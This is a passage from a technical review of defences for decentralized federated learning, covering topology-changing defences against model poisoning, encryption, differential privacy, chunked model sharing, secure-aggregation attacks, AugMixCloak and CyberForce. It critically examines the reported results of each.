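To test whether the defence works in larger networks, Feng and colleagues repeated two attacks with 20 fully connected nodes, six of them malicious. F1 on CIFAR-10 was about 50 per cent, well below the 70 per cent they report for ten nodes. The number of training images in honest hands, assuming equal shares, makes the difference look stranger:

| CIFAR-10, fully connected, alpha = 0.5 | Images held by honest nodes | F1, in per cent |
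|---|---|---|
| 10 nodes, no attack, plain averaging | 50,000 | 58 |
| 10 nodes, 70% malicious, changing neighbours | 15,000 | about 70 |
| 20 nodes, 30% malicious, changing neighbours | 35,000 | 49 (random labels), 51 (noise) |

Part of the drop could come from smaller local datasets. With 20 nodes, each node has about 2,500 images instead of 5,000, so it trains a weaker model in each round, and ten rounds may be too few to make up for this. But the honest nodes in the larger network together have more than twice as many images as the three honest nodes in the smaller one.

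The result for ten nodes is surprising because it is higher than with no attack. Feng and colleagues attribute this to nodes connecting to others with similar models, which reduces the effect of non-IID data. This could raise F1 if each node's test examples have the same mix of classes as its training data. For example, a node trained mostly on cats and dogs would benefit from neighbours trained on the same classes, but much less so in a test on all ten classes. The network could also split into groups that never learn from one another.

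The test data may also have influenced the choice of neighbours. According to the paper, nodes measure loss on a validation set, but Zeng's code uses the local test set. If the final F1 scores are computed on the same examples, choosing neighbours this way would inflate them.

Zeng's thesis casts doubt on the improvement. It reports an F1 of 76 per cent for CIFAR-10 with plain averaging, a fully connected network and no attack, but does not state how uneven the data were in that run. The paper's highest figure for this setting is 73 per cent, with almost even data. Compared with 76 per cent, the defended result of 70 per cent would be a small loss.

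The paper describes the defence as resilient in the larger network, but every run in the 20-node test included both an attack and a defence. Without runs for comparison, an F1 of 50 per cent could mean that the defence worked perfectly and 20 nodes cannot do better in ten rounds, or that it failed to stop some of the damage.

### Scoring nodes that are not neighbours

To connect to a new node, the framework needs that node's similarity and loss, which it can calculate only from the node's model. Yet Feng and colleagues state that their method sends no additional information over the network.

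This could be true of a network that starts fully connected. Every node receives every model in the first round, so it only has to drop the bad neighbours. In a star, an outer node receives only the hub's model. If the hub is malicious, the node can detect a problem from the hub's high loss, but Zeng's code would not help it find a replacement, because the code scores only the models that a node received in the current round.

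Networks that began as stars recovered in Zeng's tests, so models must have travelled further than one link. The simulation platform spreads models through the network before training starts, and it may have passed some on later. A real network would have to send those models too, as well as carry the traffic over the new links. If seven honest nodes start in a ring and end up all connected to one another, each sends six models per round instead of two.

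The Voyager team compared the network traffic of Voyager in a ring with that of Krum in a ring and Krum in a fully connected network. They concluded that Voyager caused no significant increase compared with the fully connected network. This does not settle how much traffic Voyager adds for the owner of a ring, because a fully connected network already has every possible link.

More connections also create more opportunities for inference attacks. A curious node sends unpoisoned models, so it gets good scores and other nodes seek it out as a neighbour.

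### How much of the target moves?

In practice, the framework is an anomaly detector that acts by changing the topology, and its best results owe little to the unpredictability that moving target defence is supposed to rely on. Given the same scores, a node always makes the same changes to its neighbours. Once the honest nodes have connected to one another, they have no reason to change neighbours again. Only the choice of aggregation rule is random, and it gave little protection by itself.

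It therefore shares the weaknesses of other anomaly detectors. The attackers in these tests did not try to stay within the thresholds. An attacker who receives a victim's models and knows the gap of 0.1 could send models whose scores form a continuous chain from honest to harmful, and DBSCAN would group them all together. Feng and colleagues assume that attackers cannot see honest nodes' scores, but an attacker can use a neighbour's model to calculate its similarity to that neighbour. They leave optimised attacks for future work.

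Dropping neighbours also has a drawback when there is no attack or only a weak one. Zeng suggests that honest nodes sometimes cut one another off by mistake, which would explain why proactive changes did slightly worse than no defence when one of ten nodes was an attacker. Nodes with rare data are most at risk, and an average F1 over all honest nodes could hide the harm to them.

### Later work on choosing neighbours

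No other group seems to have repeated the tests of Voyager or the 2024 framework, but others have developed the idea. *Deep Learning based Moving Target Defence for Federated Learning against Poisoning Attack* (2025) describes a defence that changes which devices take part in training. It predicts each device's reliability from its network traffic, then uses reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) to choose trustworthy participants with good connections. It therefore does not have to recognise a poisoned model by its parameters. The method is for systems in which edge servers combine the models, so it does not show how a DFL node could gather the same information about nodes it has not dealt with before.

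*Trust-Aware Topology Learning for Dynamic Decentralized Federated Learning under Adversaries* (Vaishnav, Rangwala and colleagues, 2026) addresses attackers who lie about the topology, a threat that the Zurich tests left out. A node that searches through its neighbours' neighbours has to believe what those neighbours report. Nodes can discover the exact topology despite $k$ liars only if the network stays connected after losing any $2k$ nodes. A ring can split when it loses two nodes, so it fails this condition even with one liar.

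Their protocol, DMTT, works with an uncertain map of the network. Nodes sign their reports about connections, and each node looks for corroboration from other sources and records how often each source has been right. It then averages only with nodes that it can reach, that have reported reliably and whose models suit its own data. Vaishnav and colleagues tested this with 100 moving devices and non-IID recordings of human activity from wearable sensors. Between 10 and 80 per cent of the devices were malicious, sending false reports about the topology and adding noise to their models.

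They also compared the defences with nodes that trained alone, which the earlier work had not done. None of Krum, BALANCE and UBAR consistently beat this baseline. DMTT beat it on both datasets at every share of malicious nodes tested, with accuracy above 86 per cent on one dataset and 82 per cent on the other. But at the highest shares it was only slightly better than training alone. Resisting a large malicious majority may therefore involve little more than each node training on its own data.

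The false reports in these tests were easy to detect. Each malicious node reported connections only to other malicious nodes, while also sending its model to honest ones. An honest node that received the model could immediately detect the false report, because that node was missing from the list of neighbours. A false report would be harder to detect if it listed the malicious node's real neighbours but added invented connections to other nodes, because an honest node would have to rely on witnesses to check those.

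## Protecting training data and messages from inference and interception

Changing neighbours helps a node avoid poisoned models, but it does not stop eavesdroppers or curious neighbours, who don't have to send anything harmful. Defences against them limit what they can read or what they can infer from it.

### Securing the link

An eavesdropper on an unencrypted link can copy every model sent over it. The pattern of messages is also useful to a poisoner, because a node that exchanges models with many others is probably a hub.

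An eclipse attack cuts a node off from everyone except the attacker. The attacker can fill all of the node's connections with malicious nodes or redirect its traffic. The victim then averages only models that the attacker supplies, so a poisoner controls everything it learns from others. The attack also helps with inference, because an attacker who knows every model in the victim's last average can work out the victim's next gradient.

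Martínez Beltrán and colleagues built a security module against these attacks and added it to the Fedstellar platform. The module combines encryption with two forms of moving target defence.

Each node encrypts its messages with AES, a fast cipher that uses a single key for both encrypting and decrypting. It sends that key to its neighbours encrypted with RSA, a slower cipher with separate public and private keys. A central controller checks each node's credentials, issues its certificate and schedules new keys. The nodes average models without a server but still depend on the controller for security, and an attacker who took it over could admit fake participants.

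The first moving target technique is random neighbour selection. In every round, each node picks new neighbours from all the participants, so an attacker cannot tell in advance which connections to control. If a node picks five of 49 others and the attacker controls ten of the 49, the chance that all five are malicious is about 1 in 7,600 in any one round. But the node also exposes its model to more participants over time. A particular curious node has a 10 per cent chance of being among five fixed neighbours, but an 88 per cent chance of being picked at least once in 20 rounds of random selection.

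The second technique regularly changes each node's IP address and port, the numbers that tell a network where to deliver a message. The node picks new ones at random from a pool and sends them to its neighbours in an encrypted message before switching. An outsider then has to find the node again, but a malicious neighbour does not, because it receives the new details too.

#### What the module costs

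The team ran the module on eight small computers (five Raspberry Pis and three similar Rock64 boards) and on 50 simulated devices. The nodes trained a digit classifier on MNIST for an hour. The attackers tried to eclipse one node by altering routing tables so that its traffic came to them. The table gives averages per node.

| | F1 (%) | Processor use (%) | Memory use (%) | Traffic (MB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
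| 8 devices, no security or attack | 97.0 | 54.4 | 32.0 | 110.1 |
| 8 devices, encryption | 94.0 | 60.7 | 33.9 | 185.1 |
| 8 devices, encryption and switching | 92.5 | 63.0 | 35.9 | 226.0 |
| 50 simulated, no security or attack | 98.9 | 62.4 | 27.0 | 429.9 |
| 50 simulated, encryption | 95.5 | 66.1 | 29.5 | 448.4 |
| 50 simulated, encryption and switching | 93.8 | 68.0 | 31.0 | 480.8 |

Processor use and traffic peaked at 68 per cent and 480.8 MB in the simulated network with the full module. Martínez Beltrán and colleagues report an average F1 of 95 per cent, which matches the mean of all six scores in the table, including the two from runs without an attack. The four secured runs averaged 94 per cent.

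The extra traffic is hard to interpret. The full module doubled traffic on the physical devices but added only 12 per cent in the simulated network. Encrypting a model hardly changes its size, so the 68 per cent increase from encryption alone on the physical devices probably has another cause, such as the attack or the way the software packages messages. The team attributes the lower F1 scores to the extra computation, but the attack could also explain them, because the baseline runs did not include one.

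The team never ran the attack on an undefended network, and did not measure whether the attackers isolated their target or read its messages. The experiment therefore gives a rough idea of the module's overhead but not of how well it works. AES and RSA are standard ciphers, so the protection encryption gives against eavesdroppers does not depend on this experiment. Protection against eclipse attacks is less certain, because encryption and certificates can stop an attacker from impersonating the victim's neighbours but not from blocking their messages.

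### Adding noise with differential privacy

Encryption does not stop a legitimate neighbour from inferring private facts, but a node can make its model less informative before sending it. Differential privacy does this by adding random noise, and guarantees a limit on how much any one training example can affect what the node reveals.

Suppose two datasets, $D$ and $D'$, are identical except for one example. A training procedure $M$ is differentially private if, for every set $S$ of possible results,

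$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

Epsilon ($\varepsilon$) limits how much more likely any result can become because of that one example. Delta ($\delta$) is a small allowance for exceptions. If delta is zero, an attacker who starts out thinking that an example is equally likely to be a member or not can become at most 52 per cent sure when epsilon is 0.1, and 73 per cent sure when it is 1. When epsilon is 8, the attacker could become 99.97 per cent sure, so the guarantee means very little.

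The privacy guarantee covers one example, not one person or node. If a node has ten photos of the same person, the factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ for that person can grow to $e^{10\varepsilon}$. Epsilon also grows with the number of training steps, because each step reveals a little more about the data.

#### Clipping and noise

Tomassen (2026), in *Topology-Aware Privacy Amplification in Decentralized Learning*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, tested the usual method in DFL. Each node changes its own training so that it doesn't have to trust anyone else to add the noise. For a batch of $B$ examples, it calculates a separate gradient $g_k$ for each example and then combines them as

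$$\tilde g = \frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_{k=1}^{B} \frac{g_k}{\max(1,\ \lVert g_k \rVert / C)} + \eta\right)$$

The division inside the sum clips each gradient to a maximum length of $C$. If $C = 1$, a gradient of (3, 4), whose length is 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). Without clipping, a single unusual example could change the model so much that no reasonable amount of noise would hide it. The noise $\eta$ contains one random number per parameter, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma C$. The node then updates its model with $\tilde g$ as usual.

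Large models get more noise in total because noise is added to every parameter. If a model has a million parameters, $\sigma$ is 0.5, $C$ is 1 and a batch has 100 examples, the noise vector typically has a length of about 5 after division by $B$, while the averaged gradient has a length of at most 1. Training can still make progress because the noise points in a new random direction at each step and partly cancels out over many steps, while the useful part of the gradient adds up.

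Tomassen measured how noise affected accuracy in a random network of 100 nodes, each with about eight neighbours. The task was to classify small photographs from the CIFAR-100 dataset into 100 classes, and a prediction counted as correct if the true class was among the model's top five. Accuracy was 48 per cent without noise and 23 per cent with a $\sigma$ of 0.5 and a $C$ of 1.

In return, the noise made membership inference no better than guessing. Tomassen measured the attack by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random training image above a random new one, and averaged the AUC of each node's most successful attacking neighbour over the nodes. This average fell from 97 to 46 per cent, where guessing gives 50.

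These conditions exaggerate both the privacy risk and the harm that the added noise does to the models. Each node had only about 400 training images, or four per class, so the models memorised them easily. Nodes with more data could use larger batches, which reduce the effect of the noise, and their models would probably leak less even without it.

### Sending each neighbour part of the model

A node can also reveal less by sending only part of its model. Tomassen compared two ways of splitting a model into chunks:

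- **One chunk per neighbour.** A node with eight neighbours splits each block of parameters into eight pieces and sends a different piece to each neighbour. It reshuffles the pieces every round. If a block is too small to split, one random neighbour gets all of it.
- **A fixed number of chunks.** Every node splits its model into the same number of pieces, whatever its number of neighbours, and sends the same randomly chosen selection to all of them.

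In both cases, the receiver averages only the parameters it received and keeps its own values for the rest. A curious neighbour also substitutes its own parameters for the missing ones, then runs membership inference on the resulting model.

The table shows how the first method performed in different topologies, each with 100 nodes.

| Topology | Accuracy (%): whole models / chunks | Attack AUC (%): whole models / chunks |
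|---|---|---|
| Ring | 42.9 / 41.6 | 98.8 / 96.6 |
| Star | 42.5 / 27.4 | 97.6 / 99.2 |
| Grid | 46.4 / 44.1 | 97.6 / 86.7 |
| Random, about 8 neighbours | 48.1 / 45.4 | 97.1 / 73.3 |
| Random, about 16 neighbours | 48.9 / 45.9 | 97.0 / 64.3 |
| Fully connected | 49.2 / 46.4 | 96.9 / 60.9 |

The attack was nearly perfect in every topology when nodes sent whole models. Sending chunks instead made it much less effective in dense networks, where each neighbour gets a small piece of the model, but made little difference in a ring, where each neighbour gets half.

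In the star network, splitting models into chunks protected only the hub. The hub could split its model 99 ways, and the AUC for attacks on it fell to 61 per cent. An outer node has only one neighbour, so it sends its whole model as a single chunk, and the AUC for attacks on outer nodes was over 99 per cent. Accuracy also collapsed, probably because each outer node received only about a hundredth of the hub's model and so learned little from the rest of the network.

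A fixed number of chunks avoids this inequality. The next table compares this approach with other defences in the random network with about eight neighbours per node. ChunkDP, Tomassen's own method, combines noise with one chunk per neighbour. Nodes with few neighbours add more noise because they get little protection from chunks.

| Defence | Accuracy (%) | Attack AUC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | 97 |
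| 8 fixed chunks | 47 | 70 |
| 128 fixed chunks | 32 | 56 |
| Noise only | 23 | 46 |
| ChunkDP | 30 | 53 |

Eight fixed chunks gave slightly more privacy and accuracy than one chunk per neighbour, so adapting to the topology brought no benefit by itself. ChunkDP recovered some of the accuracy lost when noise was used alone. With accuracy and privacy weighted equally, ChunkDP scored slightly higher than the other methods in this network, but 64 fixed chunks scored highest in a network twice as dense. Tomassen offers no formal privacy guarantee for ChunkDP, because each node reduces its noise by a rule of thumb.

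The attackers in these tests were limited because they did not work together. When a node sends one chunk of its model to each neighbour, colluding neighbours receive different chunks and can combine them. In a ring, a node's two neighbours together get its whole model in every round. With fixed chunks, all neighbours get the same pieces, so they gain nothing by colluding in that round.

The attackers also didn't keep pieces from earlier rounds. A neighbour that receives a random tenth of a model each round will have seen about 96 per cent of it after 30 rounds. The pieces come from different versions of the model, but those versions are very similar late in training. Tomassen excludes this attack, arguing that nodes could hide which of them sent a piece. Without that protection, a neighbour that kept these pieces could probably do better than the table suggests.

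### Secure aggregation

Secure aggregation lets each node see only the weighted sum of its neighbours' models, so in principle it protects individual models without making the average less accurate. One common method uses masks that cancel out. Suppose two neighbours hold 4 and 9 for some parameter and agree on a secret random number, 20. One sends 4 + 20 = 24, and the other sends 9 − 20 = −11. The receiver adds the two messages and gets the correct total, 13, but neither message reveals its sender's value.

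With a server, there is only one such sum per round, but in DFL every node receives its own sum, and these sums overlap because nodes share neighbours. If one node learns $a + b + c$ and another learns $a + b$, they can subtract one from the other to get $c$. Pasquini and colleagues had already pointed out this weakness.

A colluder can sometimes work out an honest node's model from a single sum. Suppose it has two neighbours, an accomplice and an honest node, and all three models have equal weight in the average. If the colluder's model is 0.2, the accomplice's is 0.3 and the average is 0.4, the honest node's must be 3 × 0.4 − 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.7.

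#### Separating the models with lattices

These calculations need known weights and a convenient arrangement of nodes. *When Topology Betrays Privacy*, a paper by Yu and colleagues from a computer security conference in November 2026, shows that colluders can often separate the honest models without knowing each model's weight in their sums.

They rely on a node using the same weights for every parameter. Suppose three colluders share two honest neighbours, A and B, and receive the sums A + B, A + 2B and 2A + 3B. The colluders see only the totals. If A and B hold 5 and 7 for one parameter, the totals are 12, 19 and 31. If they hold 2 and 10 for another, the totals are 12, 22 and 34. The first two totals add up to the third both times, as they do for every other parameter. The weights must then follow the same rule, as A's (1, 1 and 2) and B's (1, 2 and 3) do.

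This rules out most possible weights but not all of them. The weights 1, 0 and 1 would also fit, for example. The colluders therefore continue in three steps:

1. They list the candidates made up of small whole numbers. For this they use lattice reduction, a technique from codebreaking that searches the whole-number combinations of a set of vectors for short ones. Real weights are fractions, so the colluders first multiply them by a common denominator.
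2. They discard combinations that conflict with what they know about the network, such as which nodes are neighbours or that the weights at each node sum to 1.
3. They use the remaining weights to solve for the honest models with ordinary algebra.

In the first round, when all nodes start from the same parameters, the colluders can also calculate each node's update and try gradient inversion on it. In later rounds they recover the honest nodes' models but cannot calculate the updates exactly.

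#### How often the attack works

The attack needs at least as many colluders as honest nodes to separate, and the colluders must receive different sums. In a fully connected network with equal weights, everyone receives the same sum, so extra colluders learn nothing new. In sparse networks, the colluders can break the problem into small groups of nodes. Even in networks of 100 or 200 nodes, most of these groups contained no more than ten.

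Yu and colleagues tested the method on random networks of 10 nodes and 20 links, running 100 trials per setting. When 60 per cent of the nodes colluded, the list of candidates contained all the true weights in 98 trials, but it had about 1,500 entries on average. When 80 per cent colluded, the list contained all the true weights in every trial and had only about 18 entries. In networks of 20 nodes and 40 links, the method succeeded in 72 per cent of trials when 70 per cent of the nodes colluded, and in 97 per cent of trials when 80 per cent colluded.

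Whether the colluders can choose among the candidates depends on what they know about the network. The paper details ten networks with 70 per cent of the nodes colluding, and in seven of them, colluders who knew their neighbours' identities could narrow the possibilities to a single set of weights. With 60 per cent colluding, they could do this in only one of ten, and colluders who knew nothing about their neighbours were left with between 22,000 and 11.6 million possible sets. The lattice calculations in these examples took less than a second on a personal computer.

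A wrong set of weights can still reveal private data, because it may be correct for some of the nodes. In a test on tweets, one wrong set recovered "Where are all the banana slugs?" word for word. In tests on photographs, several wrong sets produced recognisable versions of the originals. Each node in these tests trained on a single example, which makes reconstruction much easier. Further tests used batches of up to eight images and included only trials in which the colluders had found the correct update. Reconstructions from these updates were about as good as those from the real ones, so secure aggregation gave no further protection once the colluders had separated the models.

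The attack's main limitation is that it needs so many colluders. As the colluding share rose from 40 to 60 per cent, the proportion of honest nodes that the attackers could not reach in a single round dropped sharply. Below 40 per cent, the simple subtractions are usually the greater danger. They expose an honest node if it is the only honest neighbour of some colluder, which can happen in a sparse network with few colluders.

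#### Noise as a countermeasure

Differential privacy is the only countermeasure that Yu and colleagues tested, and its effect depends on where the noise is added. If each honest node adds noise to its model before aggregation, every sum contains the same noisy models, so the colluders can still separate the sums into individual noisy models. The noise protects the training data, but secure aggregation adds little protection.

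Adding noise to the sums themselves breaks the exact relations between them. This stopped the original attack completely, but a version designed to tolerate errors still found between a quarter and a half of the true weight vectors, too few to recover the models. This result is preliminary, and better noise-tolerant attacks may follow.

A DFL network cannot rely on the node that receives the sum to add this noise, because a colluding node would leave it out. The protocol has to add the noise before revealing the sum. Senders could perhaps do this by using fresh noise for each neighbour's sum, so that no two sums contain the same noisy model, but the team did not test this.

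Rounding also introduces errors, but the error-tolerant attack still worked on all three datasets with a normal amount of rounding, to eight decimal places. With rounding to four, it found only half of the true weight vectors. Coarse rounding might therefore hinder the attack, though nobody has shown that a network could train well with it.

### AugMixCloak

Outsiders may be able to query a finished model without seeing its parameters, for instance through an app, and run membership inference on its answers. *AugMixCloak* (Ren, Feng and colleagues, 2025) is designed to prevent this by altering training images when someone submits them as queries. The defence needs no change to training.

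#### Recognising and altering a query

Each node first calculates a perceptual hash for every image in its training data. An ordinary hash changes completely if a single pixel changes, but nearly identical images usually have the same perceptual hash. When a query arrives, the node looks for the query's hash in its own list. If the hash is not there, the search extends to the node's neighbours, then to theirs. If no node has it, the model answers the original query.

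If any node has the hash, the node that received the query alters the image in two steps. First, it applies one or more changes from a list of 12 standard ones, such as flipping, rotating, blurring or cropping. The remainder after dividing the hash by 12 determines where in the list to start. For example, a hash of 24,648 leaves a remainder of 0, so a node set to make two changes would use the first two, a flip and a rotation.

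The node then blends the result with a ghostly composite image that captures the main pattern of variation in one class. The hash determines the class. Each pixel becomes

$$I_{\text{fused}} = \alpha\, I_{\text{aug}} + (1-\alpha)\, I_{\text{pca}}$$

where $I_{\text{aug}}$ is the altered query and $I_{\text{pca}}$ is the composite. With an $\alpha$ of 0.8, for example, a flipped photo of a dog might contain a faint car but would still be recognisable as a dog.

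Ren and colleagues describe this as a moving target defence, but they deliberately made it alter a given image in the same way every time. If the changes were random, an attacker could send the same image many times and average the answers.

#### Results on five datasets

The tests used ten nodes in fully connected, ring and star networks. *Design and Implementation of an MTD-based Mitigation Approach for Membership Inference Attacks* (Ren, 2025), the thesis behind the paper, lists the datasets as CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Fashion-MNIST, Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet-10. The team left out MNIST because membership inference rarely succeeds on it even without a defence.

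The attackers used both thresholds and classifiers trained on shadow models. With the defence, the F1 scores of their attacks fell to about 0.5, the same as random guessing when half of the images are members. Accuracy on new images hardly changed, as expected, since the node alters only images whose hash matches a training image. Ren and colleagues also report that the defence protects better than methods that reduce overfitting during training.

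An attack with an F1 near 0.5 can still be harmful. For example, an attack that finds only 35 per cent of the members, but is right 90 per cent of the time when it names one, has an F1 of 0.5 and is a serious breach for the people it names. Ren chose a different strength of defence for each dataset, and wrote a script that searches for the settings that bring the attacks' F1 scores closest to 0.5. The defence may therefore work less well against attacks it was not tuned for.

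An attacker who knew about the defence could also try to detect it, for example by changing an image just enough to give it a different hash and comparing the model's answers to the two versions. A large difference would suggest that the node had altered its answer to the original, which it does only for training images.

The shared lookup creates a more direct leak. A participant can check whether someone trained on a particular medical scan by sending the scan's hash to its neighbours and waiting for a yes or no, without attacking the model. Nodes could avoid this by checking only their own lists, but that would leave other nodes' training images unprotected.

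Even without the lookup, AugMixCloak would not protect a node from its neighbours, because it alters the images sent to the model but not the model's parameters. A neighbour that has received those parameters can run the original image through its own copy of the model.

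## Combining detection, classification and moving target defence

No single defence protects against every attacker, so a node needs several. It can run them independently, or link them so that an alarm from one determines what another does.

### One alarm from start to finish

Suppose a node has ten neighbours, and malware on one neighbour starts adding noise to the model it sends. In a linked design, the node responds in four stages.

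The anomaly detector flags a neighbour's model when it is unusually far from the node's own. It passes on the neighbour's identity, the model and a score, but it cannot distinguish between noise, flipped labels and unusual data as the cause. Later stages can correct a false alarm but not a missed attack, because a model that scores just below the threshold is never passed to them.

The classifier then estimates the cause. It might give a probability of 70 per cent to added noise, 10 per cent to flipped labels and 20 per cent to honest but unusual data. If it passes on only the most likely cause, the next stage cannot take into account the 20 per cent chance that the neighbour is honest.

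The policy selects a response, such as ignoring the model, replacing the neighbour or switching to a more robust aggregation rule. A good choice depends on how much harm each mistake would do, as well as how likely it is. Suppose keeping a malicious neighbour does 10 units of harm and dropping an honest one does 4. If the neighbour has an 80 per cent chance of being malicious, the expected harm is 8 for keeping it and 0.8 for dropping it. If the classifier wrongly puts the chance at 20 per cent, the estimates become 2 for keeping it and 3.2 for dropping it, so the policy keeps the attacker.

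Finally, the node checks whether the response worked. This is difficult if it dropped a neighbour, because alarms about that neighbour stop whether or not it was malicious. The node could keep scoring the neighbour's models for a few rounds without averaging them in, or check whether its own loss improves. If the policy learns from a faulty check, it will repeat the mistake after later alarms.

A curious neighbour never triggers this sequence, so protection against inference has to be active all the time.

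### How errors combine

Running defences side by side can greatly reduce missed attacks. If three defences miss 10, 20 and 50 per cent of attacks, and their misses are independent, all three miss only 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 1 per cent. But if the other two also miss every attack that the best defence misses, the combined miss rate stays at 10 per cent. Two filters that measure the distance between models are likely to both miss LIE, which keeps that distance small.

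Errors compound when each stage depends on the one before. If the detector catches 90 per cent of attacks, the classifier correctly identifies 80 per cent of those, and the moving target defence policy then chooses a response that works against half of the correctly identified attacks, the system stops 36 per cent of all attacks (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5).

False alarms matter more when attackers are rare. If a node has one attacker among its ten neighbours, a detector that catches 90 per cent of attackers and wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest nodes will flag on average 0.9 attackers and 9 × 0.05 = 0.45 honest neighbours, so a third of the neighbours it flags are honest. If the node tests all its neighbours every round and drops each one it flags, an honest neighbour has a 64 per cent chance of being dropped within 20 rounds, assuming errors are independent from round to round.

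A second detector can confirm the first one's alarms. If the second catches 80 per cent of attackers, also has a false alarm rate of 5 per cent, and makes mistakes independently of the first, only 3 per cent of the neighbours that both flag are honest. However, the pair catches only 72 per cent of attackers. If both detectors instead mistake the same honest nodes for attackers, perhaps because those nodes have rare data, 38 per cent of the neighbours they both flag are honest, a higher share than with one detector. Acting on an alarm from any detector increases false alarms. Three independent detectors that each wrongly flag 5 per cent of honest nodes will together flag 14 per cent of them.

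### CyberForce

The closest match to the full sequence is *CyberForce* (Feng, Huertas Celdrán and colleagues, 2023), a system for removing malware from devices. Ten Raspberry Pis, used as ElectroSense radio sensors, learned together which moving target measure works against which malware. The team attacked each sensor with six malware programs.

An autoencoder on each device learns normal behaviour from 85 kinds of system event, recorded in five-second windows. When behaviour looks abnormal, a neural network called the agent chooses one of four measures:

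- changing the device's IP address, against programs that let an intruder control the device or steal data from it
- creating dummy files for ransomware to encrypt
- changing file extensions so that ransomware does not recognise the files
- reshuffling and cleaning the system's software libraries, against rootkits

Two minutes later, the autoencoder checks the device again. The agent gets a reward of +1 if behaviour is back to normal and −1 if it is not. Through trial and error, it learns to estimate the total

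$$G = R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \dots$$

for each measure, where $R_1$ is the next reward and $\gamma$, set to 0.5, makes later rewards count for less. If an episode ends when a measure succeeds, choosing the right measure first is worth 1, and choosing it second is worth −1 + 0.5 = −0.5.

The agent maps behaviour directly to a response without identifying the attack, so it does the jobs of both the classifier and the policy. It doesn't need labelled attacks, provided that the rewards are correct.

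#### Errors in the feedback

The autoencoder recognised over 99 per cent of attacks before any response, and correctly identified 99.54 per cent of normal windows. But a day contains 17,280 five-second windows, so the remaining 0.46 per cent would cause about 80 false alarms a day. The agent's four options do not include doing nothing, so it would respond to each false alarm with an unnecessary change.

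The check after a response is much less reliable. The table shows how often the autoencoder gave the intended verdict, in per cent.

| Malware | After a correct measure (should be normal) | After a wrong measure (should be abnormal) |
|---|---|---|
| Ransomware_PoC | 100 | 100 |
| Bdvl (rootkit) | 99.5 | 48–60 |
| Beurk (rootkit) | 100 | 0–0.1 |
| The Tick (remote control) | 99.6 | 0–0.1 |
| Jakoritar (remote control) | 100 | 0–0.3 |
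| Dataleak (data theft) | 99.5 | 0 |

For four of the six programs, the device looked normal to the autoencoder after almost every wrong measure. Feng and colleagues conclude that the autoencoder gives the agent precise feedback, but on these figures the agent would be rewarded for almost any choice against these programs. Perhaps the wrong measures also reduced the malware's activity for a while, or the autoencoder failed to detect that it was still running. In either case, the agent could not learn from these rewards which measure removes the malware.

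Yet the agent chose the right measure more than 98 per cent of the time when all the devices had encountered all six programs. This is hard to explain if it learned only from the autoencoder's outputs. The team may instead have trained it on the known correct answers, which a device facing unknown malware would not have. Training on those answers would also fit the team's poisoning test, in which attackers swapped the labels for normal and malicious behaviour.

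#### Learning from other devices

Sharing the agent's parameters made learning faster. With ten devices, the shared agent reached 96 per cent accuracy after 400 episodes per device, compared with 1,300 for an agent trained in one place. The ten devices ran 4,000 episodes in total, so sharing shortened training but did not reduce the total number of episodes.

The team also tested whether devices could respond to malware that none of them had encountered. The table shows the agent's percentage accuracy with plain averaging.

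| Malware missing from all training data | 10 devices | 20 devices |
|---|---|---|
| The Tick | 100 | 100 |
| Jakoritar | 100 | 0 |
| Dataleak | 94 | 0 |
| Beurk | 94 | 0 |
| Bdvl | 95 | 0 |
| Ransomware_PoC | 33 | 81 |

With ten devices, the agent usually did well because it had encountered related malware that requires the same countermeasure. With 20 devices, this failed for four of the six malware programs, so it was unreliable. When each device lacked three randomly chosen programs, accuracy was between 60 and 85 per cent.

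When four of the ten devices had never been exposed to Jakoritar, plain averaging still gave 99 per cent accuracy against it, but Krum gave zero. Krum adopts a single device's model, which may come from one of the devices that had never been exposed to it. However, Krum protected the agent best against noisy models. With Krum, the agent's accuracy stayed above 95 per cent even when 70 per cent of the devices were poisoned, while a single poisoned device reduced accuracy under plain averaging to about 50 per cent. This result would not apply to attackers who all send the same harmful model, because random noise pushes poisoned models away from one another as well as from the honest ones.

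CyberForce uses a server to combine the agents. In DFL, each node could average its agent with its neighbours' agents, but it would then have to filter those agents as carefully as the models it is training. CyberForce also responds only to malware on the device. It does not examine models from neighbours or limit what those neighbours can infer.

### Removing likely targets from training

*Deep Learning based Moving Target Defence for Federated Learning against Poisoning Attack* describes a server-based system that combines a traffic classifier with a policy for changing which devices take part in training. The classifier learns from labelled records of normal and botnet traffic, and estimates the probability that an attacker will control a device in the next round. The policy must drop any device whose probability is at least 75 per cent. It may also drop others if doing so is expected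 to reduce the model's error or training time.

The most accurate of the six candidate classifiers was right 88 per cent of the time but missed 88 per cent of attacks. The team instead chose one that was 77 per cent accurate, which missed 27 per cent of attacks and wrongly flagged 24 per cent of normal traffic.

In the tests, ten simulated devices in moving vehicles trained a model to detect floods of malicious traffic. The attacker took over two to four of them. If three were hijacked, the classifier's error rates imply that it would flag an average of 2.2 of them and 1.7 of the seven honest devices, so over 40 per cent of the flagged devices would be honest. The whole system still excluded 92 to 96 per cent of malicious models when attackers reversed and enlarged them. The policy may have done this by also dropping devices with lower probabilities of being hijacked, which risks losing more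 honest ones.

Without an attack, the jointly trained model was 92 per cent accurate by the fifth round. The reversed models cut this to 5 per cent. Dropping two devices at random in each round raised accuracy to 57 per cent, and the full system raised it to 88 per cent.

The system also excluded 87 to 94 per cent of the malicious models in a LIE attack. This supports combining layers, because LIE disguises the model but not the traffic that an attacker uses to take over the device. A traffic classifier and a filter on received models should therefore make different mistakes. In this test, however, LIE hardly reduced accuracy even without a defence. Accuracy with the defence reached only 86 per cent, so removing honest devices may have done more harm than the attack.

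Like the device classifiers, traffic analysis does not help when the device's owner is the attacker.

### Pooling alerts across networks

A DFL node can learn more about its neighbours if other nodes report their suspicions. Cajaraville-Aboy, Fernández-Vilas and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Orchestration Architecture for Fluid Computing*, designed a reporting system for DFL networks that span several organisations. Each node still does its own averaging, but each organisation runs a controller that collects alerts and bans suspicious nodes.

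The alerts come from the nodes' aggregation rule, WFAgg, which gives each received model a trust score between 0 and 1. Every node sends these scores to its controller. Controllers forward scores about another organisation's nodes to that organisation's controller, so each controller has all the scores for its own members and does not need the models themselves.

The controller calculates the average score for each member and a measure of how much the scores vary:

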